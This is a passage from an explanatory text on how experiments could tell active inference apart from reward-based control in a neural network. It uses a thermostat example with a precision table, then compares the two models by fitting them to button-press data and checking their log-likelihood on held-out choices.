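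| Precision of the sensor | Reacts only to the reading | One prior, at 21 | Separate belief and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

The calculation assigns a precision of 1 to the expectation of 15 degrees, or to the single prior at 21. As the sensor gets worse, a network whose belief is separate from its goal relies more on its knowledge that the room is usually cold, so it heats more. A network that works like the simplest active inference thermostat, with one prior serving as both expectation and goal, heats less. If the experimenter then tells the network to aim for 25 degrees, the push to heat should rise by 4 at every level of sensor precision in a network with a separate preference, but by an amount that varies with sensor precision in a network with only one prior.

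A rising push would be good evidence that the network has a goal distinct from its beliefs. But any competent controller that estimates the temperature and then acts on the estimate would also show a rising push, so it would not be evidence for active inference in particular. Only the version with one prior would produce a falling push, and a network that behaved that way would control the temperature poorly.

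The remaining test is to fit an active inference model and a reward-based model to the same behaviour, then see which better predicts behaviour that neither was fitted to. An experimenter could fit both to equal numbers of trials with the random pattern and the box with two objects, then use them to predict how often the network presses for the box with eight. Suppose the network presses 20 per cent of the time for the pattern and 33 per cent for the two objects. Nothing in the reward-based model distinguishes the buttons, so its best fit is the average, 27 per cent, and it predicts the same for the box with eight. If the network then pressed 67 times out of 100, the log-likelihood of the active inference model would be about 35 nats higher, which is overwhelming evidence in its favour.

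The rival model should be as good as its supporters can make it, so it should include a bonus of w for each nat of information. Active inference as described here fixes w at 1, and a network that pressed 40 times out of 100 would count against it. But a modeller could easily add a parameter for how closely choices follow G, and then w is no longer fixed. The two models would then have the same equation and make the same predictions, so no held-out data could favour either. An experiment could still establish whether a network values information when it brings no reward, and whether the same w predicts its choices in unrelated tasks.
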